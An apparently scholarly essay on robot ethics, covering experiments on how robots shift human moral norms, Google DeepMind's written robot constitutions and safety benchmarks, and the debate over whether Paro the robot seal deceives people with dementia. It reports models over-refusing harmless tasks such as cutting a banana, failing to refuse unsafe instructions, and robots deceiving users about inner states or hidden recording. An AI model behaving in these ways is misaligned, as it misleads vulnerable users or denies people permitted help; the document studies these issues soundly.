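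The following year, Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the experiment with videos of a person talking to a Pepper robot. The wrongful order was now to knock over a computer. Of 60 participants, 58 passed an attention check, leaving 29 in each group. Ratings of permissibility rose more in the group that saw the wrongful order, by about one standard deviation (95% credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6). The Bayes factor was about 310, meaning the data were about 310 times more probable if the groups differed than if they did not. Participants also became more likely to think that the robot would consider the act permissible.

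These effects are large, but the study design does not establish their cause. Only one group heard a person order a robot to damage equipment, so the order alone could have changed people's minds, even without the robot's question, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. Participants may also have kept the norm but changed their view of the facts. A viewer who hears a laboratory worker calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over might reasonably infer that it was already broken. The ratings also measured only what participants thought the robot may do, not whether they became more willing to damage a computer themselves.

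A later experiment removed the first of these doubts. Jackson and Williams (2022) showed 80 people a video in which an office worker, alone with Pepper, asks it to steal the cash box. In one version Pepper asks whether the worker means the green box or the red one, and in the other it says that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 19. Since everyone saw the worker give the same order, the robot's reply must have affected their judgments.

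The experiment cannot show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it, because no group saw the order without a reply and nobody gave ratings beforehand. The video also ended before the worker could choose a box and the robot could refuse, as it eventually would have.

The 2019 experiment counts as a replication of the 2018 one, but both came from the same laboratory, as did the 2022 study. No independent team appears to have published a replication attempt, successful or not. The participants were all American, watched or read about robots for a few seconds, and answered immediately. It is reasonable to believe that a robot's reply can shift what people say about an act they have just seen it discuss, but no one knows whether the shift lasts or affects what people do.

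### Influence without responsibility

Even a small effect of this kind is a problem for the constraint view. The robot in the videos never knocks over a computer or steals anything, so a limit on its actions would have nothing to block. An ethical governor like Arkin's, which checks actions before the machine carries them out, would allow the robot's question. Yet the robot may still change the norm its makers built it to obey, even though it is not answerable for anything.

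If a robot learns norms from what it observes, a change it causes in a norm could reinforce itself. Suppose a family discourages phones at dinner, and the robot has assigned a strength of 0.2 to bringing one to the table. The father asks the robot to fetch his phone, and it does. The others see this and start bringing theirs. The robot observes more phones at dinner and raises the strength to 0.4, which makes it fetch them more readily. The rule has weakened even though nobody in the family decided to change it and the robot was accurate at every step.

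The experiments partly support the participation view, since they suggest that a machine without feelings can affect how people judge right and wrong. Jackson and Williams go beyond their data when they call robots "active participants in the communal process of creating, maintaining, and altering norms". They leave open whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect on people's judgments. A film or an advertisement can also change what people consider acceptable, but we don't usually call either one a participant. The better argument for calling the robot a participant is that it answers a particular person about a particular act, as a colleague would. Even so, influencing norms does not give anyone a right to a say in them, and the influence is not necessarily good.

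### Choosing better norms

A defender of constraint can reply that these problems call for more careful constraints, and that designers could start by choosing norms better. Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups that ask people whether they endorse a norm or only follow it because they think others expect them to, and they want designers to include marginalised groups. This should reduce norm biases and pluralistic ignorance, though people who hide their views from neighbours may also hide them from a focus group.

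The reply also needs a standard for choosing. If a community strongly demanded segregation, that norm would have a strength close to 1, and nothing in the notation would mark it as wrong. The moral and legal norms in Malle and colleagues' starting set could overrule it, but they must come from a source other than observation of the community. On the constraint view, they can come from general values that are already available.

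Following existing social norms gives less guidance when the robot's role is unclear. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Coeckelbergh and Nyholm, 2025) argues that the right norms depend on the relationship an AI system serves in. In its example, a lonely person confides in a chatbot, which declines to discuss personal matters. This refusal is reasonable from a mathematics tutor but alarming from a mental health screener. Similarly, a robot in a living room might count as an appliance, a guest or a nanny. When a parent loses their temper, a guest says nothing, but a nanny may have to speak up. The family's existing norms cover guests and nannies but don't settle which of them the robot resembles.

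### Robots that object

Engineers can also have the robot refuse wrongful orders openly. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, argue that moral competence includes communicating well about morality as well as deciding well. They wrote a program for this purpose that handles ambiguous orders, and it produced the refusal in the cash-box video.

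1. It lists the things the speaker might mean.
2. It checks each of them for forbidden actions or results.
3. If several acceptable meanings remain, it asks which one the speaker intended.
4. If only one remains, it says that it is assuming this one and goes ahead.
5. If none remains, it refuses and gives the reason.

When someone tells the robot to get "the vase" and one vase is plastic while the other is too fragile for it to carry, the robot says it will fetch the plastic one. Participants in the 2022 experiment found the robot that refused to steal more intelligent than the robot that asked which box, and they found its response more appropriate.

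This fixes the flaw that Jackson and Williams identified, at least for actions that someone has thought to forbid. But a robot that objects enforces a norm, which raises again the problems of paternalism and of the pressure that Küçükuncular describes. Jackson and Williams also cite earlier work showing that people like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal does not match the seriousness of the offence.

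Coggins and Steinert argue against paternalism using John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. The principle suggests that a robot may refuse to steal from a colleague but should not refuse to bring a competent adult a second slice of cake. Some cases remain hard, such as a parent telling the robot to lock a child in a bedroom, but the principle would rule out the robot that ignores swearing. Designers cannot avoid the issue by making the robot neutral, because if the experiments are right, a bland question also has an effect.

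### Rules that may be bent

Some norms cause problems only when a robot applies them too literally. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) write about the "spirit of a norm", which a rigid reading can miss. A household robot might have a rule never to open a closed bathroom door. The rule protects privacy, but anyone who accepts it would want the robot to go in if someone were lying injured on the floor.

The adjustable care robot that Ramanayake and Nallur simulate could handle such cases because it is allowed to depart from its rules, a practice they call pro-social rule bending. It decides whether to do so by looking up the most similar cases that its expert has judged. The system can then show which of those cases led to the decision, so a care worker can trace a mistake to its source.

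The method works well when somebody has already judged a similar case, but the program picks the nearest case even when none is similar. It might match a silent bathroom to a case in which a resident was ignoring a reminder.

Bending a rule in front of people carries a further risk if Jackson and Williams are right about robots' influence. A family that sees the robot open the bathroom door may conclude that closed doors matter less. The robot could reduce this risk by explaining why it came in, just as the objecting robot gives its reasons. If the grandfather had only fallen asleep in the bath, he may want the robot to wait longer next time or call his daughter first. The family can't learn from the stored cases how long the robot should wait for him.

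## Google DeepMind's written rules for robots

Arkin, the Andersons and Malle's group all had to turn moral rules into logic or numbers before a robot could use them. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can use rules written in ordinary English. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used such models to run robots and have given the models lists of written rules, which they call robot constitutions. People can read the list to see what the robot must not do, and those with access can change the rules by editing the text.

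### A constitution for office robots

An early constitution governed a fleet of one-armed robots on wheels that worked in four office buildings for seven months. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, explain that the robots were gathering examples for training other robots, so they had to find their own tasks among whatever objects lay about. A language model proposed the tasks under four kinds of rule:

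- Foundational rules, adapted from Asimov's laws, told the robot not to injure people, to protect itself and to obey orders.
- Safety rules kept it away from living things and from sharp or electrical objects.
- Embodiment rules described the limits of its body. It could lift nothing heavier than a book and do nothing that takes two arms.
- A guidance rule passed on a human command, if there was one, such as to look for gardening tasks.

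The team adapted Asimov's laws, dropping the duty to prevent harm because the robot could do so little. They also put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robot through their requests than to be endangered by it.

The software used the constitution twice each time a robot stopped in front of a table or counter.

1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, described the scene and listed objects in it.
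2. A language model read the constitution and the description, and proposed tasks.
3. The language model then received the constitution again with the list of proposals. It either assigned each task to a method, such as a scripted grasp or a human operating the robot remotely, or rejected it and named the rule it would break.
4. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

In one test, the proposals included cutting paper with scissors. Without the constitution, the model assigned this task to the human operator, but with the constitution it rejected the task under the rule about sharp objects.

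The screening was unreliable. Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposals and judged 31 of them unsuitable. The model rejected 17 of those, along with 28 acceptable proposals, and human operators had to stop the other 14. The constitution made more difference in five scenes that the team had filled with hazards, including knives and lifelike toy animals. It raised the share of safe proposals in those scenes from 18% to 70%, and applying it again at the screening step brought the share to 83%.

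Written rules constrain a robot more loosely than a withdrawal limit constrains a cash machine, because a language model has to interpret them and may do so wrongly, whereas Arkin's governor evaluates a formula. Ahn and colleagues therefore kept ordinary safeguards. A person usually had to keep the robots in sight, each robot had an emergency stop button and paused if its joints met too much force, and staff cleared away dangerous objects beforehand.

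### Rules generated from imagined accidents

A team can write a dozen rules by hand, but homes contain more hazards than anyone will think of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) wanted models to generate both the descriptions of hazards and the rules. They use "semantic safety" to mean respecting the many common-sense limits that are hard to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Their ASIMOV benchmark, a standard set of test questions, draws its situations from three sources.

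Some situations begin as photographs of ordinary homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras on their heads. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edits the photograph accordingly. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new picture, with instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Other situations come from reports by American hospital emergency departments, which a model rewrites from the injured person's point of view. The rest are ethical dilemmas, some of which a model reproduced from science fiction.

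The whole collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people judged only 1,140 of them.

For each altered photograph, the model also wrote rules that would have prevented the accident. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." A program then assembled constitutions from thousands of such rules, adding a rule only if the list did not already cover it and it created no ethical conflict. Some of the results were not sensible, such as a rule that the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, although Sermanet and colleagues point out that a hospital might want that rule.

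### One rule before and after amendment

Rules written for one situation tend to fail in another, so Sermanet and colleagues automated the search for exceptions. A language model invents a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, then amends the rule to handle that case. It repeats this until it finds no more cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

One example is an amendment to Asimov's First Law. Under the original wording, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A hypothetical robot surgeon would therefore have to refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because cutting a patient open injures them. The amended law keeps the original wording but adds a clause beginning with "unless", which replaces the absolute ban with the aim of minimising harm and so allows the robot to operate.

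The amendment solves the surgery case but probably allows too much. Taken literally, a rule of minimising harm would also allow a robot to injure one bystander to save two others. Surgery is acceptable mainly because the patient has agreed to it and it is for the patient's own good, and an exception limited to those conditions would have been safer. A later round might expose this problem and lead to a narrower clause. But Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules had become general and wordy, and they warn separately against constitutions that aim only at the greatest overall good.

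### Agreement with human judgements

To score a constitution, the researchers gave a model the list of rules, a situation and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction broke the rules. They counted a yes as a judgment that the instruction was undesirable. The score is the percentage of the model's judgments that matched the human verdict. When testing a model without a constitution, they asked it directly whether the instruction was undesirable.

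They ran a second test to show how much the written rules contribute when the model's own judgement is no help. They told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution it had. The table gives some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Rules | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
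| Asimov's three laws | 3 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 3 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Short generated list | 32 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Short generated list after five rounds | 32 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| "Good person" constitution after one round | 2 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Long generated list after ten rounds | 128 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The top score that Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the last row. In the ordinary test, the constitution in that row raised agreement by about four percentage points over having none, which removes a quarter of the errors. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model without rules, because it had to answer a vaguer question. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score may be partly due to chance.

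Amending the rules improved the short generated list considerably but made Asimov's laws worse. Evidently, an exception that fixes a rule in one imagined case can make it work less well in ordinary ones.

The two-line constitution did better in the ordinary test than the list of 128 detailed rules. It contains few instructions, so most of its score must come from what the model had already learned in training about how decent people behave. The long list is more useful when the model's own judgement fails, as the last column shows. But it runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues say people should carefully review a constitution before using it, and it seems unlikely that a care home manager would read one this long.

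The researchers also tried a constitution on live video. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana, on the ground that bananas are fragile. It rejected cutting an egg because the egg was a living thing, and Sermanet and colleagues did not call this a mistake, since people disagree about using animals for food.

### From the second benchmark to the robots of 2026

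*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written injury scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures paired with limits on a robot's body. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the danger, judge how serious it is and say whether telling the grandmother would help.

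The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios, but the best of them judged the effect of an action correctly only 74% of the time. They did worse with the robot's physical limits, which they broke in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In a typical test, the instructions limited the robot to lifting 10 kilograms with each arm or 20 with both, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle. As with Arkin's governor, a good rule is little help if the robot misjudges what is in front of it. Jindal and colleagues reduced these errors by training models to reason through the written limits before answering, and the trained models did better than all the leading ones.

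The newest robots in the series date from 30 July 2026. As in the original *Gemini Robotics* (2025), one model reasons about the task and another turns the plan into movement. The new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can run a humanoid that tidies a room. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model also stops the humanoid when a person comes near and lets it continue once the area is clear.

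Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the reasoning model as a supervisor. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls involving the movement model, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help matters most for the dispute between constraint and participation, because it gives someone nearby a chance to decide. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that only check whether a robot accepts or refuses, and also assesses whether it chooses to recover alone or hand over to a human.

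Current models still differ in what they refuse. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six of them on four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped object. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused that instruction in most trials, but the other two models did not.

Google DeepMind does not claim that these measures guarantee safety. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, and requires users to exercise discretion before using it in commercial or public settings. These terms seem to exclude a robot that manages a patient's medicine. On its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. It adds that the ability of an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, to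 stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

### Are revised rules still predetermined?

Critics of the constraint view object to predetermined norms, but a constitution amended over ten rounds hardly looks predetermined. A defender of constraint can reply that starting from given values doesn't require keeping the first draft, just as legislatures amend statutes and engineers revise safety standards after accidents. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks constraint prevents moral rules from changing.

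Automatic amendment is a weaker reply to the participation view, because all ten rounds can take place before the robot meets anyone it will live with. The amended rules can therefore still be predetermined. The cases that prompt the amendments come from a language model rather than from anyone's experience of living with a robot.

Suppose a robot helps a woman with arthritis at home and follows a rule from one of the generated constitutions, that it should "obtain consent before performing any actions". An automatic search would probably soon produce the case of someone lying unconscious and add an exception for emergencies. It is less likely to find that this woman feels humiliated when the robot asks thirty times a day whether it may pick up a cup, but still wants it to ask before opening her wardrobe. She may not have known this herself until she had lived with the robot for a month.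 If her daughter then edits the rule, the new rule is not predetermined, because it comes from their experience with the robot.

Current models seem able to follow such edits. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, supplies house rules in plain language. Its researchers reversed the rules in 57 cases where a model had behaved correctly, and the model also behaved correctly under the reversed rules in 56 of them. The cases covered only 11 episodes and excluded models that had failed under the original rules, but the result suggests that the models were following the written rules and not just common custom.

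As with Arkin's governor, though, whoever can change the rules controls the robot. The daughter might prefer a robot that tells her whenever her mother drinks wine. Such conflicts are common enough that *RobotValues* (2026) builds a test from everyday household situations in which the values of the people affected conflict. A constitution can record how the mother and daughter settle their disagreement, but neither should be able to settle it alone just because she has the password.

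The household cannot edit what the robot's model learned in training. The success of the two-line constitution suggests that much of a robot's conduct depends on that training, so some of its norms would remain predetermined even if the household rewrote every line of the constitution.

### Who gets to amend the rules

Sermanet and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They insist that humans have the final say. They do not recommend a universal constitution, because a factory and a hospital need different rules. They suggest that voters drawn from the group that will use the robot could decide which behaviour is desirable. Rules that win very high agreement everywhere would form a shared base, and each place would adapt the rest. They did not attempt such a vote because they considered it too large for the project.

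The people who judge the test cases have some influence, since their verdicts decide which constitution looks best, but they are not the people who will live with the robot. For the later benchmark, Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question about injuries and threw out scenarios on which they disagreed too much. This makes sense for burns and poisoning, where there is usually a right answer, but a designer deciding how often a robot should ask permission mainly needs to know where people disagree. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) instead compares robots' choices with the moral judgements of particular cultures, which are closer to the users' own, though a culture is still much larger than a household.

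A defender of constraint should conclude that the view allows rules to be revised, but that premise 1, that the rules are already available, holds only for general values and fairly settled matters of physical safety. The detailed rules for a particular home do not exist until people work them out. *ARC* (2026) makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The defender therefore needs rules about who may change which rules. One reasonable division would let the manufacturer set the rules on knives, hot pans and lifting limits, and let the people who live with the robot decide when it speaks, which rooms it enters and how often it asks.

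Defenders of participation should object that the people affected by a robot's rules have no guaranteed say in changing them, rather than describe constraint as a set of fixed rules. Written constitutions make this problem easier to fix than it was with the Andersons' robot, whose principle a patient could not have rewritten. But defenders should also accept that some rules can't be negotiated in each household, such as how much weight a robot may lift over a child's bed, because a family's experience is a poor way to find the safe limit.

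Letting people edit a robot's written rules may still fall short of what the participation view asks for. The woman with arthritis might just start waving the robot away without ever putting her complaint into words, and a robot that changed only when someone typed a new rule would keep asking about the cups. There is also little evidence about what people do once they can set rules. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on families who use language models for learning, found that researchers more often record the rules families expect to want than the rules families follow in sustained use.

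## Paro the robot seal and the charge of deception

The care and household robots discussed so far raise moral questions mostly about how they should do their work, but Paro's only work is keeping someone company. The Japanese roboticist Takanori Shibata created this furry robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, and care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. Its 1993 prototype was little more than a box with a wagging tail, according to Science Norway's *Robot care*. The later version weighs about as much as a newborn baby, moves its flippers and tail, opens and closes its eyes, and makes the sounds of a real seal pup. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, adds that a simple model of emotions lets Paro display happiness, anger or sleepiness, and that it can learn to respond to a name. It recharges through a plug shaped like a baby's pacifier.

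Paro is meant to replace animal therapy. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* that at least half of the people in long-term care in Australia, Britain and the United States have dementia. More than half of these people have symptoms such as agitation. Doctors often prescribe psychotropic drugs first, although these have side effects and uncertain benefits. Visiting animals can help, but some residents fear them and someone has to look after the animals. Dumouchel adds that twenty people all trying to care for a dog can overwhelm it.

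In a typical encounter, a carer puts the seal in a resident's lap. The resident strokes its back, and it raises its head and coos. She talks to it, it moves again, and she strokes it again. She may ask whether it is hungry or call a neighbour over to look. Critics object that she may believe the robot enjoys this, which it does not.

### The charge of deception

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed children and older people with social robots. Many said that they and the robot loved and cared for each other. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, Turkle argues that these machines press our "Darwinian buttons", such as a child's urge to nurture or an old person's memories of past loves. The robot cannot return the affection, so users have only the illusion of a relationship. Turkle fears that people will come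 to prefer this illusion to the company of other people. She concludes that such machines "should not be allowed into the realm of human relationships".

In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, explain why a robot might mislead people more than a toy does. A child who makes a teddy bear talk supplies the voice and knows it is pretence. A puppet moves without the child's help, but a child left alone with it soon sees through the illusion. A robot keeps acting when the child is alone with it. The Sharkeys cite a ten-year-old who took a robotic doll home for several weeks and explained that it had become more outgoing because "she really knows me".

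Whether Paro deceives anyone depends partly on what deception is. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that it requires intentionally creating a false belief, and Paro can comfort people without anyone passing it off as a real seal. In reply, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who is deceived. Some people with dementia believe that an ordinary baby doll is a real baby and will give up their own bed for it, although the manufacturer only meant to sell a toy. By the same reasoning, Paro deceives anyone who comes to believe that it is sentient or fond of them.

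This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes deception easier to excuse. The Sharkeys accept that some deceptions are harmless or even beneficial, and call a deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. For example, a family might visit less often because they think the seal is meeting their mother's needs, or she might neglect other residents to attend to it. The Sharkeys also describe the stricter position of the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that imagining a relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is. That duty is hard to apply to someone with advanced dementia, who may no longer be able to fulfil it.

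In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes several forms of robotic deception. In superficial state deception, a robot gives signs of an inner state it lacks, which is what critics accuse Paro of doing. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity it has. For example, a toy seal that secretly recorded conversations for an advertiser would wrong its user even if she knew it had no feelings.

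Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, offers an alternative to the charge by comparing technologies like Paro to stage magic, in which the performer and the audience create the illusion together. People can enjoy a magic trick without being fooled by it. The Sharkeys reply that this is less likely to hold for young children and for older people with cognitive limitations, the people most likely to be given Paro or something like it.

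The deception charge fits the constraint view well, because the rule against deceiving vulnerable people existed long before robots. Under Turkle's version of the charge, social robots would be kept out of people's relationships altogether. The Sharkeys propose prohibiting sensitive uses, including those with young children and vulnerable older people, until the manufacturer shows convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must. They also want limits on exaggerated advertising, such as the claim that the toy robot Cozmo had "real emotions".

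Under the British principle against deceptive design, a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Paro's pacifier, which makes recharging look like feeding, is hard to reconcile with this. The pacifier is also relevant to infantilisation, which *Granny and the robots* lists alongside deception as a concern about robots in elder care. But the Sharkeys doubt that constant reminders that a robot is a machine would solve the problem. A seal that kept saying it had no feelings might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort it was meant to provide.

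### Damiano and Dumouchel's answer

Damiano and Dumouchel's case for a genuine relation with a robot that feels nothing has four steps.

1. Treating a thing as an agent is a way of interacting with it and does not require a false belief about its mind.
2. An emotion is a moment in the affective coordination between agents, not a private event inside one of them.
3. A robot can take part in affective coordination.
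4. So people can have a limited but genuine affective relation with a robot.

For step 1, Damiano and Dumouchel imagine borrowing a jigsaw, a kind of power saw, from a friend who says "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" The friend is warning the borrower to treat the saw gently and trusting them to work out how. Nobody would conclude that the friend believes the saw has moods. A complete list of the saw's faults would describe the machine and dictate how to handle it, but it would not do the same thing as the warning. Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that are not human, is primarily "a tool for interacting". They add that very young infants can coordinate their actions with another person's without attributing beliefs to that person.

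A study that Sharkey and Sharkey cite against robots gives this step some support. Preschool children played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. About two-thirds credited AIBO with mental states, and the children gave very similar answers about the stuffed dog. But in 2,360 recorded interactions, they were more apprehensive with the robot and more often behaved as though it could respond to them. The Sharkeys infer that children's words are a less reliable guide than their behavior. The result also fits Damiano and Dumouchel's view that people can treat a thing as an agent without holding any special belief about it.

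The jigsaw is an easy case, though, because its owner clearly doesn't believe it has moods. A resident who asks a nurse whether the seal has had its supper may mean the question literally. Damiano and Dumouchel concede that treating something as an agent often leads people to form beliefs about its mind, and that these may be true or false. Step 1 therefore shows only that a relation with Paro need not rest on a false belief. The people who know a particular resident would have to judge whether she holds one.

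Step 2 is more radical. Turkle allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Damiano and Dumouchel trace this contrast to Descartes, who assigned thought to an immaterial soul and feeling to the body. Cognitive scientists replaced the soul with computation, which any suitable machine can run, so a machine could think. Feelings were still seen as private events in a living body, so an expression of feeling without such an event had to be false.

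In their 2020 article, Damiano and Dumouchel start instead from a question that people face before they can cooperate: "who do you want to play with?" Economists' models of coordination leave this question out. They assume that the players have some interests in common and describe how they will reach a shared goal. People answer the question through affective coordination. Suppose Anna and Ben have just met. Whether Anna likes Ben depends partly on whether he likes her, and the same is true for Ben. Neither can settle the matter alone, so they settle it together through tone of voice, posture and gesture, mostly without noticing.

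On this account, an emotion is a moment that stands out in the process, perhaps because the two have reached a stable attitude or because one attitude has suddenly reversed. Damiano and Dumouchel compare being sad to being taller than someone. John is the one who is taller, but only in relation to somebody else. Expression comes before emotion, because the emotion results from an exchange of expressions.

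Step 3 depends on how a robot is built. In what engineers call the affective loop approach, the robot responds to the user's expressions with its own, which prompt further responses from the user. Damiano and Dumouchel hold that such robots are affective agents, not merely "emotional regulators" such as stuffed toys or comfort food.

Paro is a difficult example for them. They describe it as a robot whose realistic animal appearance encourages people to treat it as an agent despite its limited social abilities. The resident's readiness to act may change a good deal during an encounter, since she may start to talk or decide to stay in her chair. Stroking Paro may change which sounds and movements it makes next, but Paro has no attitude towards her that the two of them need to settle. The coordination is lopsided, and a robot that adapted more closely to its user would suit the theory better.

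Even if the first three steps are right, step 4 answers Turkle only if "genuine" means what Damiano and Dumouchel mean by it, that the person and the robot really do influence one another. Turkle's concern is that nobody loves the resident back. A resident who enjoys the seal's company gets what she thinks she is getting, but one who believes that the seal misses her at night is mistaken, even if she and the seal do coordinate as Damiano and Dumouchel describe.

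### Why they think condemnation leaves ethics powerless

Damiano and Dumouchel also object that if every social robot is a fraud, as Turkle's position implies, ethicists can only tell engineers to stop building them. They expect engineers to ignore this advice and develop their own guidelines, which would probably reflect common prejudices and economic interests.

They add that the condemnation would fall on the wrong projects. Robots for therapy and care usually need ethical approval, so a committee that rejects all social robots can block them, but it has less influence over entertainment robots. Calling a robot's responses fake may also make violent games with robots easier to excuse, since the robot's suffering would also count as fake.

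This is a good argument against excluding all social robots, although a judgement can be correct even if engineers ignore it. It does not work against the Sharkeys, who said in 2010 that they had no ethical objection to robots in therapy, in education or as toys. Their later proposal would require evidence about each sensitive application. Under that proposal, a regulator could approve a robot for stroke patients and reject one meant to mind babies. Their approach is already case by case, and it differs from Damiano and Dumouchel's mainly in requiring the manufacturer to provide the evidence before selling the robot.

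### DeLancey's objections

DeLancey disputes step 2 by pointing out that people have emotions when they are alone. A person far from anyone else can be terrified by a flood, delighted by a shiny rock or sad that a favourite tree has fallen. He adds that inner emotions make coordination possible. If DeLancey sees through a window that Tom is angry, he can decide how to approach him. Tom is alone and unaware of being watched, so his anger cannot be a relation between the two of them.

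Damiano and Dumouchel have two possible replies. They say that another person need not be the cause or the target of an emotion. This may account for delight at the rock, if part of the delight is in imagining showing it to a friend, but it helps little with terror at the flood. They also accept that their definition excludes some of what people ordinarily call emotions, just as physics departs from everyday ideas about motion. But if terror at a flood doesn't count, they are no longer addressing Turkle's question, which was whether a robot has anything like the fear and love that people ordinarily have.

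DeLancey's second objection is that people fake emotions all the time. He gives the example of "Stacey", an automated sales caller that pretends to have dropped the phone and gives a nervous laugh. Damiano and Dumouchel explain sincerity as consistency in how one party behaves towards another. DeLancey also thinks that inconsistent behaviour reveals insincerity, but he adds that a sincere display must match what the person feels.

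The two accounts disagree about someone who pretends perfectly. A carer might secretly despise a resident but treat him warmly for ten years. By the test of consistency she is sincere, which seems wrong however well she has behaved. Paro has no contrary feelings to hide, so it does not deceive in the way she does. But to explain what is wrong with Stacey's laugh, we have to say that it suggests embarrassment where there is none. The theory therefore needs inner states to describe both cases.

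DeLancey's objection about the stuffed toy is easier to answer. Damiano and Dumouchel can reply that a stuffed toy never responds, so it cannot take part in a loop. Their book gave grounds for the objection, but the 2020 article distinguishes robots from toys.

DeLancey's objections therefore defeat the claim that emotions are wholly relational, but they do not rule out affective coordination, since DeLancey accepts that emotional expressions serve to coordinate people. The participation view requires only that robots can join in such coordination, which is compatible with people having private feelings and Paro having none.

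### The Australian trial

If a robot differs from a toy because it responds, switching it off should make a difference. Moyle and colleagues tested something close to this in 28 care facilities in south-east Queensland in 2014 and 2015. The 415 participants all had a diagnosis of dementia and were aged 60 or over, with an average age of about 85. The researchers randomised whole facilities so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seals.

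Nine facilities, with 138 residents, received Paro. Ten facilities, with 140 residents, received Paro with its robotic features disabled, which the researchers called a plush toy. The other nine, with 137 residents, continued usual care. In the first two groups, a research assistant gave each resident a seal for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The assistant used the same introductory script each time and then left the resident alone with the seal.

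The researchers scored videos for how long residents spent showing various emotions, looking at the seal and so on. They subtracted each resident's score for the 15 minutes before a session from the score for the session. The table gives the differences between groups after ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant.

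| Outcome | Paro compared with toy | Paro compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Positive verbal engagement with the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Neutral expression | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) |
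| Reduction in agitation | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |

Residents looked at the working Paro more than at the disabled one, by 0.61 standard deviations. The effect on verbal engagement was smaller, at 0.29. Both seals reduced the time residents spent with a neutral expression. Paro also increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but by only 0.20 and 0.12 standard deviations. When staff rated agitation on a questionnaire, the three groups did not differ, though many staff did not complete it.

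Only Paro beat usual care, but this does not show that it gives more pleasure than the toy, because the direct comparison is consistent with anything from no advantage to a modest one. Paro's advantage was clear in the first week, at 5.51 points (2.95 to 8.06), but by the fifth it had shrunk to 1.62 and was no longer significant. The difference in looking was still 12.31 points in week ten, although residents in both groups looked less over time. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found almost no sign of a lasting effect.

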